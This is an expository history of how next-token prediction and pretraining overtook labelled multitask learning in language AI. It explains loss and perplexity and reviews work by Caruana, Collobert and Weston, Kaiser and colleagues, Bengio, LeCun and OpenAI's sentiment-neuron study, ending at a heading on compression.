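# Self-supervised pretraining and multitask learning: how scaling text prediction produced abilities its advocates did not foresee

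## The two training methods and what counts as a surprise

Multitask learning and self-supervised learning are two ways of training a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. In multitask learning, one network trains on several tasks at once so that what it learns for one helps with the others. Each task usually has its own set of human-labelled examples. In self-supervised learning, the targets come from the data itself. The most important case for language is text prediction, in which a network called a language model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The right answer is the word that actually follows in the text.

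Until about 2018, many researchers who wanted one system that could translate, summarise and answer questions expected to get it by training on many labelled tasks together. The systems that did become general were trained to predict text on a very large scale, and as they grew they gained abilities that their builders had not listed in advance. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a university textbook, places the turning point in 2019. Before then, people usually solved a language problem by labelling data and training a classifier, a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels. Afterwards, a user could type a question and let a language model continue the text.

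### One sentence, two methods

A sentiment analysis system, which tells favourable text from unfavourable, can learn from the sentence "Anna loved the new museum in Vienna" only after somebody has marked it "positive". To learn from the same sentence, a translation system needs a translator's version, such as "Anna liebte das neue Museum in Wien", and a system that finds names needs an annotator to mark Anna as a person and Vienna as a place. Each label was made for one task, so a fourth task would start with no labelled examples.

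Multitask learning lets the labels for one task help with others. Usually, a shared body of the network turns the sentence into lists of numbers, and each task has a small output part that works from those numbers. An error on any task changes the weights of the shared body, so the examples with marked names can improve the translations, since it helps in both tasks to treat "Vienna" as the name of a city. But if two tasks push the shared weights in opposite directions, training on one can make the network worse at the other, which is called negative transfer. Even where sharing works well, people still have to produce labels for every task.

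Translation has far more labelled data than most tasks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained translation models on about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, that a task usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which would be hard to collect for something like critiquing a short story.

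A language model gets its targets from the same sentence without any annotator. After "Anna" the target is "loved", and after "Anna loved" it is "the". If each word and the full stop count as one unit, the sentence yields seven targets after its first word. Models actually use tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin write that the natural sequence of words "is its own supervision", which is what "self-supervised" means. Any text will do, so far more training data is available than with annotation. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the targets, but people wrote the text, developers have to filter it, and whether developers owe the writers anything is still disputed.

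The connection between predicting the next word and tasks such as sentiment analysis or translation is less obvious. In *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*, a Stanford lecture course, Yang shows students sentences with a gap and asks what a network could learn by filling it. In one, a reviewer says that the only value they got from two hours in the cinema was the popcorn and the drink, then writes "The movie was ___." To give "bad" a higher probability than "good", a network has to recognise the reviewer's opinion, even though no one has labelled the review. Other gaps require knowing where Stanford is or which article goes before "fork". Yang is more cautious about a gap at the end of the Fibonacci numbers, noting that models do not learn that sequence as such. The examples show what the training signal contains, but how much of it a given network learns has to be tested by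 experiment.

### Loss and perplexity

Training needs a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For language models the number is the cross-entropy loss, usually just "the loss". At each position one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next and computes its negative logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and small probabilities give large losses. The loss on a text of T predictions is the average:

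L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

Here is the calculation for the example sentence, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | loved | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Anna loved | the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Anna loved the | new | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Anna loved the new | museum | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Anna loved the new museum | in | 0.50 | 0.69 |
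| Anna loved the new museum in | Vienna | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Anna loved the new museum in Vienna | . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average is 2.0. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly to lower this average, then repeats the step on the next batch of text.

Perplexity makes the loss easier to picture. It is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among roughly seven equally likely tokens. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* give the example of a model that rolls a fair die with one side for every word in its vocabulary. Its perplexity equals the size of that vocabulary.

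Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language of three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89, although three words are still possible at every step. The chapter also reports results for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Using the preceding word as well reduced this to 170, and using the two preceding words reduced it to 109. Two words of context therefore lowered the loss from about 6.9 to 4.7.

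Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary of tokens, because a model that cuts words into smaller pieces makes more predictions, many of them easier. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a German title of 12 words that comes to 27 tokens. The lowest possible loss is above zero, because no reader could be certain that the next word after "Anna loved the new" is "museum". A lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on tasks such as translation but does not guarantee it, so Jurafsky and Martin advise testing on the real task whenever possible.

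### From a trained predictor to a useful system

Nearly all the large language models in this history use the transformer, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced for translation. Earlier recurrent networks processed a text one position at a time, with each step depending on the previous one. A transformer instead uses attention, which computes how relevant every other position is to a given position and forms a weighted sum of the information at those positions. In networks that generate text, a mask blocks all later positions. Training can therefore handle every prediction in a passage at once without giving the network access to the words it must predict. This suits processors that do many calculations in parallel. The larger of the two original models trained in three and a half days on eight such processors.

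Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. It uses broad data and comes before any adaptation to a particular use. A language model is pretrained by repeating the procedure above over billions or trillions of tokens. This produces a set of weights, which can be adapted into a working sentiment classifier in several ways.

One way to adapt a pretrained model is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Yang describes this as using lots of text to learn general things first, then a few labels to adapt to the task. Fine-tuning still needs labels, though fewer than training from scratch. It produces a separate set of weights for each task unless the developer fine-tunes on many tasks together. Developers later did this, combining pretraining with multitask learning.

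In zero-shot use, the model gets no further training and no examples. The user writes a text whose natural continuation is the answer. To classify sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin give the model a text that begins "The sentiment of the sentence", quotes the sentence, and ends with "is:". If the model gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative" as the next token, the sentence is classified as positive. This turns the task into next-token prediction, which is what the network was trained to do. The method works only to the extent that the text makes the right answer likely, and it often fails with a model that has only been pretrained. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was told to translate "The small dog" into French and produced "The small dog crossed the road."

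In-context learning adds a few solved examples to the prompt, the text that the user supplies. In Yang's example, the prompt pairs "thanks" with "merci", "hello" with "bonjour" and "mint" with "menthe", then ends with "otter" alone, and the model continues with "loutre". The model's weights don't change, so whatever it gained from the examples is gone when the next conversation begins. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, and called this few-shot learning.

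Some earlier writers called all prompting "zero-shot", with or without examples, because the weights stay fixed. Here the term means prompting without examples. The word "learning" is also open to question. Brown and colleagues deliberately left undecided whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve the results. This favours recognition, at least in part, because the improvement would be strange if the model were learning the task from those answers.

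### Three predictions about a larger model

Suppose a laboratory has trained a language model and plans another ten times the size. The laboratory might predict that the new model will have a lower loss, that it will be better at tasks in general, or that it will be able to do a particular thing the old one could not. These are separate predictions, and getting one right is weak evidence of getting the next one right.

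The loss is the most predictable of the three. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compare model size, data and computing time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction: the loss falls steadily when all three grow in proportion, and stalls when one runs short. The fit is close enough for a developer to estimate the loss of a model before paying for it. (The formulas come later, with the dispute over sudden abilities.)

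The claim that models improve at tasks in general is less precise. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and averaged their scores over 42 benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. The average rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples. They warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure, and they were right to, since an average can rise even if some of the scores in it don't. Even the largest model did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Ganguli and colleagues call both the falling loss and the general improvement "smooth general capability scaling", but the two are better kept separate because they are only correlated on average.

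Particular abilities can also improve abruptly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues point out that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the model with 13 billion managed 8% and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. DeepMind's Gopher shows a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, and the full version with 280 billion reached 60%. Some of the abruptness comes from the spacing of the models. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from these figures whether accuracy on addition jumped or climbed steeply. Researchers have also disputed how much of the abruptness comes from the way the tests are scored. These doubts matter less for the question of foresight, because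 someone who had only the smaller models would have seen addition scores near zero and had little to extrapolate from.

The loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly, because any one task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The overall loss falls by 0.00005, which is too small to notice next to a value of 2.0. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather and climate, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day.

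Language models make the third kind of prediction harder still, because they accept any text as input and an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody writes the prompt that brings it out. The developers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Such discoveries can come months after training ends and surprise the people who built the system as much as anyone else.

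Whether anyone saw this coming therefore depends on which of three predictions is meant: that the loss would keep falling, that models would generally improve, or that a specific ability would appear at roughly a given size. The first was a real forecast, and correct, but it was compatible with almost any list of abilities. To foresee three-digit addition in GPT-3, someone would have had to name it beforehand and say roughly how large a model it would take. People who were right about the loss or general improvement often made no such forecast, so the historical record has to be checked for each prediction separately.

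## Before 2018: hand-built features and networks trained on several labelled tasks

In the early 2000s, software for working out who did what to whom in a sentence was usually a pipeline, a chain of separate programs in which the output of each was the input of the next. A part-of-speech tagger marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A parser used those tags to build a tree of the sentence's phrases. A semantic role labeller then used the tree to find the participants in the event. In "John ate the apple", for example, John is the eater and the apple is what he ate.

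### Features chosen by experts

*A History of Large Language Models*, a 2025 essay, recounts that most language systems ran on handwritten rules until the 1980s. The pipelines that followed used statistical methods to weight pieces of evidence, called features, but people still chose the features.

*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) lists the features that role labellers commonly used. For each phrase in the parse tree, they included its grammatical type, its main word, whether it stood to the left or right of the verb, the path through the tree from the phrase to the verb, and whether the verb was active or passive. One system from 2004 added 12 more types of feature, with 25 variants in all. Researchers chose features by linguistic intuition and then by trial and error, and had to start again for each new task. The best systems needed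 more features for more complex tasks, which was discouraging for anyone who hoped to move on from role labelling to tasks that require more understanding.

Errors also passed down the pipeline. In "The old man the boats", the word "man" is a verb. If the tagger marks it as a noun, the parser finds no verb, and the role labeller has no event to work on. A leading tagger got 97.24% of words right, but if its errors were independent, it would get every word right in only 57% of 20-word sentences. To limit the effect of parsing errors, some role labellers used several parse trees for the same sentence, and the best one of 2005 used six.

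Researchers divided the work up like this partly because nobody agreed on what a complete representation of a sentence's meaning would look like, so they had no target on which to train a single system. They did have annotated texts and standard tests for tags and parse trees. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, call the approach "divide and conquer". Most researchers also believed that a program had to work out a sentence's syntax before it could label roles, and the results supported this, since the best role labellers all relied on parse trees.

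### One hidden layer, several outputs

The standard practice in machine learning was to split a large problem into parts, learn each part separately and then recombine them. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, argued that this was sometimes a mistake, because the training data for one task can contain information that helps with another. He used a small network in which all the tasks shared a single hidden layer, a set of values computed from the inputs, and each task had its own output computed from that layer. If a feature that the layer learns for one task doesn't help another, training can keep the weight connecting that feature to the other task's output small.

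Caruana described the extra outputs as an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learning method prefer some hypotheses over others. Every learning method needs one, because many functions will fit any limited set of examples. A network with one output may settle on a hidden layer that fits the main task by accident. Training with several outputs favours a hidden layer that fits all the tasks together, which is less likely to happen by accident. The extra data can also average out noise in the main task's labels. In a 1993 paper, also titled *Multitask Learning*, Caruana had suggested that collecting extra training signals might be more practical than writing down what experts know. Extra tasks would then partly replace hand-built features.

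Caruana's medical example used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals, of whom 10.9% died. The aim was to rank new patients by risk so that those at low risk could stay at home. The records contained 30 basic measurements from before admission, such as age and pulse, and 35 laboratory results from afterwards. The laboratory results were informative, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone would not have them yet, so he used them as outputs instead of inputs. The network was trained to predict them from the 30 early measurements as well as to rank the risk, and a doctor using it would ignore the extra predictions.

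Training the network to predict laboratory results as well as risk reduced its errors modestly, by 6% to 12% depending on the share of patients it had to pick as safest. The differences were statistically significant only for the larger shares. If a network trained on risk alone picked the safest 5,000 of 10,000 patients, 193 of them would die at the error rates Caruana reports. The figure would be 182 for a network also trained on the laboratory results.

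Caruana tested whether the benefit came from the information in the extra tasks or from some other effect of the extra outputs, such as adding useful noise to the training. When he shuffled the extra targets, giving each patient somebody else's laboratory results, the advantage disappeared. He also tried predicting the laboratory results first and feeding the predictions into the risk network as inputs, as a pipeline would. This helped less than training on all the tasks together.

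### Collobert and Weston's six tasks

Collobert and Weston brought this idea to language with a network that used almost no hand-built features. They trained it on six tasks: part-of-speech tagging, chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases), finding names, semantic role labelling, judging whether two words are related in meaning, and a language-model task. The tasks shared a table that gave each of 30,000 common words a list of numbers, called a word vector, but each task had its own later layers. At each training step, they picked a task and a random example of it, then adjusted that task's weights and the shared table.

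For the language-model task, the network received 11 consecutive words from Wikipedia, or the same words with the middle one swapped for a random word, and learned to score the real text higher. Unlike the language models described earlier, it gave no probabilities for the next word. Collobert and Weston first trained the network on this task alone, for about a week on 631 million words, then used the resulting word vectors as the starting point for the other tasks. This was in effect pretraining, ten years before it became the usual way to build a language system.

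They were most interested in role labelling, which they considered the hardest of the tasks. With 50 numbers per word, the network mislabelled the following share of words.

| Tasks trained | Role-labelling error |
|---|---|
| Role labelling alone | 17.33% |
| With tagging, chunking and names | 16.36% |
| With related words | 15.17% |
| With the language-model task | 14.30% |
| With tagging, chunking, names and the language-model task | 14.44% |

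Training on tagging, chunking and name-finding together cut the role-labelling error by about one percentage point, while the language-model task alone cut it by three. Adding the three labelled tasks to the language-model task made the result slightly worse, and the same happened when each word was represented by 15 or 100 numbers. The network's lowest error was below the 16.54% of a leading system that used parse trees, so a network could label roles well without a parser.

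The comparison was uneven. Tagging and chunking used the same newspaper text as role labelling, about a million words, so they exposed the network to few new words. Another program produced the labels for names. The language-model task used more than 600 times as much text. The related-words task, whose labels came from a hand-made database of about 150,000 words, helped more than the other labelled tasks, which suggests that vocabulary coverage accounted for much of the difference. Still, Collobert and Weston could use so much text for the language-model task only because nobody had to label it.

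The 2011 follow-up gave a similar result. Starting from language-model vectors raised the name-finding score from 81.5 to 88.7 out of 100, and the role-labelling score from 71.0 to 74.2. Collobert and colleagues reported that also training the labelled tasks jointly produced "no (or only marginal) improvements". The best hand-built role labeller, which used parse trees, still scored higher, at 77.9. Giving the network a list of 8,000 known names raised its name-finding score to 89.6, just above the best earlier system.

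In hindsight, this result is evidence for text prediction over labelled multitask learning. It was easy to interpret differently in 2008, because Collobert and Weston counted the language model as one of the tasks and reported a success for both multitask learning and unlabelled data. Few others took up their approach at the time. According to *A History of Large Language Models*, neural language models took so long to train that simple word-count models remained the usual choice in practice into the early 2010s.

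### One network for eight tasks

Networks trained on labelled data replaced hand-built features first in computer vision. In 2012 AlexNet, a large network that learned its own features from labelled photographs, won an image-recognition competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. After that, it was reasonable to expect that a large enough network trained on enough labelled tasks could become general-purpose.

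*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) trained one network on an unusually wide range of eight tasks: recognising objects in photographs, captioning images, transcribing speech, parsing English sentences, and translating between English and German and between English and French in both directions. Small networks converted images, sound and text into a common format, a large shared network did most of the computation, and a command such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" specified the kind of output. All seven authors also worked on the transformer paper of the same year.

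The network learned all eight tasks but was well behind specialised systems. For photographs, the right answer was among its top five guesses 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the best system. BLEU is a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The network got 21.2 from English to German, compared with 26.0 for the best system, and 30.5 from English to French, compared with 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected the gap to shrink.

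They also compared the joint network with versions of the same design trained on one task each. These are the shares of individual outputs, such as words or labels, that each version got right.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 67% | 66% |
| English to German | 71% | 72% |
| Speech | 23% | 41% |
| Parsing | 97% | 98% |

Tasks with little data gained the most. With joint training, the share of sentences that the network parsed without any mistake rose from 11.7% to 14.5%. It rose to 12.7% even when the only other task was recognising photographs, which Kaiser and colleagues took to suggest that very different tasks can share some basic computations. But some of the gain may have come from size rather than sharing, because two of the joint network's layers each had 240 small sub-networks to draw on, compared with 60 in the single-task versions.

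### Conflicting tasks and scarce labels

An example with invented numbers shows how negative transfer happens. Suppose two tasks share one weight, w, which sets how far apart the vectors for "good" and "bad" are. A part-of-speech tagger does best when the vectors are close together, since both words are adjectives, so let its loss be w². A sentiment classifier needs them far apart, so let its loss be (w − 3)².

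If w starts at 1, the tagger's loss is 1 and the classifier's is 4. The slopes of these losses are +2 and −4, so training on tagging alone would lower w, while training on sentiment alone would raise it. Joint training adds the slopes to get −2, and with a step size of 0.1 it moves w up to 1.2. The classifier's loss falls to 3.24, but the tagger's rises to 1.44. Training settles at w = 1.5, where the slopes cancel and both losses are 2.25. Each loss could have reached zero if its task had been trained alone, so joint training causes negative transfer for both tasks.

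A larger network can often avoid the conflict. Real word vectors have many dimensions, so "good" and "bad" can be close together in one dimension and far apart in another. The harm in the experiments above was small. Name-finding raised the role-labelling error from 16.54% to 16.67% when word vectors had only 15 numbers, and joint training lowered the score of Kaiser and colleagues' network on photographs by one point. Differences of this size could be due to chance. In practice, nobody could be sure beforehand which tasks would help each other, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly. The ten tasks in the 2018 benchmark decaNLP make 45 pairs.

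Labels were probably the tighter limit, because a network could learn only the tasks that someone had annotated. Collobert and Weston noted that annotating language often requires skilled linguists. The standard training set for role labelling had about 950,000 words, and the one for recognising names had about 204,000.

The pneumonia records didn't have this problem, because the hospitals had measured the laboratory values anyway. Caruana described training on such later measurements as using the future to predict the present, and thought it would work elsewhere. A self-driving car, for example, could measure the position of road markings as it passed them, then use those measurements as training targets for what its camera had seen from further back. Text prediction also takes its targets from later in the data, using the next word as the target for the words before it.

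### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that the decline of hand-built features is part of a longer pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term. Then progress levels off, and a general method that can use far more computing power overtakes the system. Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition, where in the 1970s statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. The role labellers fit the pattern well. Their features still gave the best results as late as 2011.

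Sutton's essay is less useful for explaining why text prediction overtook labelled multitask learning, because both methods learn their features from data and can use more computing power. The supply of data matters too, because extra computing power does little for a network that has run out of labelled examples. Sutton was also writing in March 2019, when large text predictors were already overtaking older systems, so his essay can't count as a forecast.

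The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that people still build in their knowledge when they design the network, choose how to train it, and encode what they want it to learn in the labels, just as much as when they write features by hand. He also objected that Sutton left out the total cost, including training runs that only very large companies could afford.

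Brooks's point about labels is strong against labelled multitask learning. Kaiser and colleagues' network had few hand-built features for any single task, but people had prepared the right answers for all eight tasks. The point is weaker against text prediction, because the people who wrote the text were not labelling it for a machine. His points about network design and cost apply to both methods.

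## Before 2018: what advocates of learning from unlabelled data expected

Collobert and Weston's language-model task belonged to a longer line of research on learning from unlabelled data. Researchers in this line usually stated their goals, and most wanted better features for a later labelled task, so that the task would need fewer labels. Very few wrote about a network performing tasks it had never been trained on, and the clearest case came from work on text compression.

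### Bengio's neural language model

The word-count models that were standard in the early 2000s predicted each word from only the one or two words before it, typically by counting three-word sequences. Most longer sequences never occur in any training text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 possible sequences of ten words.

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues replaced the table of counts with a neural network. The network looks up a vector for each preceding word, passes these vectors through a hidden layer, and gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the vectors and the other weights together. Words with similar roles, such as "cat" and "dog", should end up with similar vectors, which produce similar probabilities. A network whose training text includes "The cat is walking in the bedroom"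 can then give a reasonable probability to "A dog was running in a room", even if that sentence is not in the text.

With 800,000 training words from a collection of English texts, the model's best version had a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best word-count model. This lowered the loss from 5.74 to 5.53. On 14 million words of news, the gap was smaller, at 109 against 117. Training took about three weeks on 40 processors, and such heavy computation kept word-count models in use for years.

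In 2003, Bengio and colleagues wanted a better language model for speech recognition, translation and information retrieval. A speech recogniser, for example, uses a language model to choose between words that sound alike. They planned to train their neural model faster and on much larger texts, but they also expected to improve it by adding expert knowledge, such as grammar and the hand-made dictionary database WordNet. They suspected that the word vectors would be better if training started from such knowledge instead of random numbers.

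### Layer-by-layer pretraining and its decline

Pretraining became popular because networks with many layers were hard to train from random weights. In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh got around this in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* by training one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the data, its outputs became the data for the second layer, and so on. A slower procedure then fine-tuned all the weights together. Their example was a network with three hidden layers that modelled images of handwritten digits together with their labels.

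In the tutorial *Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton (2007) wrote that such models could make training for classification work much better and could turn documents into short codes for fast retrieval. For classification, training on unlabelled data gave the model a good starting point for learning from labels.

The method revived interest in deep networks but didn't last. *Representation Learning*, a draft chapter of a textbook that Bengio was writing with Ian Goodfellow and Aaron Courville, credits it with notable gains "at least for the small kinds of datasets" used in the early experiments, such as 60,000 images of digits. AlexNet did not use it in 2012. With enough labels and fast enough processors, a good starting point mattered less. The machine learning researcher Sander Dieleman, quoted in FastML's *Deep learning these days*, wrote that pretraining had first made deeper networks possible but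 had since become largely obsolete.

FastML also raises a more basic objection. The same data can be described in many ways, and a network trained without labels may not find the description that the later task needs. A network that learns to reproduce holiday photographs might devote most of its weights to sky and sand, which is little help in recognising faces. This was a good reason to doubt that unlabelled data would be enough, for text as well as images.

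In *Unsupervised and Transfer Learning*, a chapter from a late 2014 draft of the same book, Bengio and his co-authors conceded that labelled data lay behind the recent industrial successes, but still thought that a key element of future advances would probably be "unsupervised learning of representations". They were right about the importance of unlabelled data. They expected it to produce better representations, meaning better inputs for other learning.

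### From word vectors to whole networks

Language researchers kept using unlabelled data, mainly through word vectors, after computer vision researchers had largely stopped. The best-known tool, word2vec, came from Mikolov and colleagues at Google in 2013. It removed the hidden layer from Bengio's model and learned the vectors through a simpler task, predicting either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. This made training fast enough to use very large texts.

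The vectors also captured some relations between words that nobody had labelled. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". But developers trained the predictor only to get the vectors. They then discarded it and gave the vectors to another network, which learned its task from labelled examples. Four years later, researchers at OpenAI still described the benefit of word vectors as letting models learn from less data and generalise better.

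A word has the same vector in every sentence, so the vectors alone can't show that "not at all as bad as some people say" is praise. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, therefore pretrained a whole network. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that help it carry information across a long text. When they trained LSTMs from random weights on long film reviews, training broke down if the network was larger or learned from longer stretches of text.

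They tried two kinds of pretraining. In one, the network predicted the next word. In the other, called a sequence autoencoder, it encoded a whole review as a single vector and was trained to reproduce the review from it. They then fine-tuned the network on reviews marked positive or negative. The table gives the share of 25,000 test reviews that each version misclassified.

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
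| From random weights | 13.50% |
| Starting from word2vec vectors | 10.00% |
| Starting from next-word prediction | 7.64% |
| Starting from the autoencoder | 7.24% |
| Autoencoder and sentiment trained together | 14.70% |

Pretraining on either task beat starting from word vectors alone. Training on the autoencoder and sentiment tasks at the same time, as in multitask learning, was worse than using no unlabelled task. This is one result on one dataset, but both cases used the same two tasks, so the difference came from training on them together instead of in sequence.

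Next-word prediction came second to the autoencoder. Dai and Le attributed this to its being a "short-term objective", which they said perhaps taught the network only to predict the next few words. The evidence for this was thin. Their text gives the error for next-word prediction as 8.98%, but their table gives 7.64%, and on a set of newsgroup emails it did slightly better than the autoencoder, with an error of 15.3% against 15.6%. Still, their explanation shows that even people who were pretraining language models had modest expectations.

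Dai and Le wanted to make training stable and use fewer labels. When they pretrained the autoencoder on 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon film reviews, its error on a set of short reviews fell from 20.3% to 16.7%. An earlier group had reached 14.6% by labelling another 215,154 phrases. Dai and Le considered their result significant because unlabelled data is much cheaper. A follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), describes the same approach for networks that turn one sequence into another, as in translation. A separate language model is trained on text in each language, and the two models' weights become the starting point for the combined network. GPT-1 and BERT, both from 2018, were also trained first on text prediction, and then the whole network was fine-tuned on labelled data.

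### LeCun's cake

In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research, compared intelligence to a cake. The cake itself was unsupervised learning, his term at the time for learning by prediction without labels. The icing was supervised learning, which uses human labels, and the cherry was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from occasional rewards.

The comparison is based on how much information each method supplies. In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, LeCun estimated this at a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in unsupervised learning. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, while a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits to store. LeCun argued that the more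 a network has to predict, the larger it can usefully be, because each example then does more to determine its weights.

He supported this with a calculation by Hinton. The brain has about 10^14 connections and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds, so determining the connections from experience would take about 10^5 constraints per second. Parents and teachers can't supply labels at that rate, but the senses can supply data.

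LeCun's main example of prediction was video. In *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments*, Piekniewski (2016) reports that LeCun named learning "folk's physics" through prediction as the next frontier. A system that could predict what happens to a falling block would have some of the common sense he thought machines lacked. It could then plan by simulating the results of its actions.

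Text had a smaller place in LeCun's plan. The abstract of his 2016 NeurIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, lists images, videos and text as data to learn from. His slides define common sense as the ability to fill in blanks, and missing text is one of several examples. Another slide example is a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, where the reader has to work out what "it" means. LeCun expected prediction to produce general knowledge of how the world works, not only better features. But he expected a separate planner to use that knowledge, and he did not propose giving a text predictor a written task and letting it continue the text.

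LeCun's count of bits made text look less promising than video. Picking the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most about 16 bits, which is near the bottom of his range for human labels. But the count doesn't measure how useful the bits are, and he called the millions of bits from unsupervised learning "unreliable". Much of what changes from one video frame to the next is the movement of leaves or camera noise.

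In the same slides, LeCun also explained a technical reason why video was harder to predict. If a ball could roll left or right, a network trained to minimise its average error will predict a blurred mixture of both. A language model avoids this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as one half each to "left" and "right", but there are too many possible video frames to list. LeCun hoped to solve this with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell predicted frames from real ones, but he said his group was "far from a complete solution".

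By October 2019, LeCun (2019) had renamed the largest part of the cake "self-supervised learning". His example was still predicting future frames in videos. He had been right that most of the training signal would come from prediction, but the first general systems came from text. (Video models improved later.)

### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017, OpenAI published the most striking result of the period in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). Earlier attempts to learn general-purpose sentence vectors had performed worse than systems trained on labels. Radford and his colleagues suspected that the networks were too small and the training texts unsuitable. One well-known system, for example, had learned from novels and was then tested on product reviews.

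They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units (numbers that the network updates as it reads) on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network's only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is nearly always one character. After a month on four graphics processors, it reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte, roughly the uncertainty of guessing between two equally likely characters.

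To test what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues froze its weights and trained a simple classifier on the 4,096 numbers. The classifier got 91.8% of a standard set of film-review sentences right, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the work, reports that 232 labelled examples were enough to match the previous best system, which had used 6,920, and that 11 were enough to match an older neural network.

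The classifier used surprisingly few of the units. The researchers found a single unit whose value rose as the network read praise and fell as it read complaints. On a separate set of long film reviews, a threshold on this unit's value classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value also changed the text the network generated. A high value produced mostly favourable reviews, and a low value produced complaints, although some of these still contained praise.

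Radford and colleagues had chosen reviews because they wanted features for sentiment, so finding some was not surprising in itself. But they had written that it was unclear whether a network could learn high-level features from such a low-level task, and in the blog post they said they were "very surprised" that a network trained to predict characters had learned an interpretable concept of sentiment. They thought it might have done so because sentiment helps predict the rest of a review. For example, after "I returned it after two days because", a network that represents the review as negative can give "it broke" a higher probability. They called the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear" and left open why so much of the information about sentiment ended up in one unit.

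The results were much weaker on text other than short reviews. On 598,000 reviews of local businesses, the classifier reached 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a simple method based on word sequences. Its accuracy improved little after about ten labelled examples, which Radford and colleagues called a "capacity ceiling". The network also did poorly at judging whether two captions, such as ones about sea turtles, had related meanings. The researchers concluded that a model trained only on product reviews can't be expected to represent such sentences well, and suggested larger models and a wider mix of text.

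This was close to the plan that later succeeded, but the goal was still to learn a good representation of a dataset and then solve tasks with "only a few labeled examples", which OpenAI described as the field's long-standing dream. The network learned to distinguish praise from complaint without labels, but the researchers needed labels to find the unit and set the threshold. They could not ask for the classification in words. As one next step, they suggested training a large network to predict video frames.

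### Compression as a test of understanding

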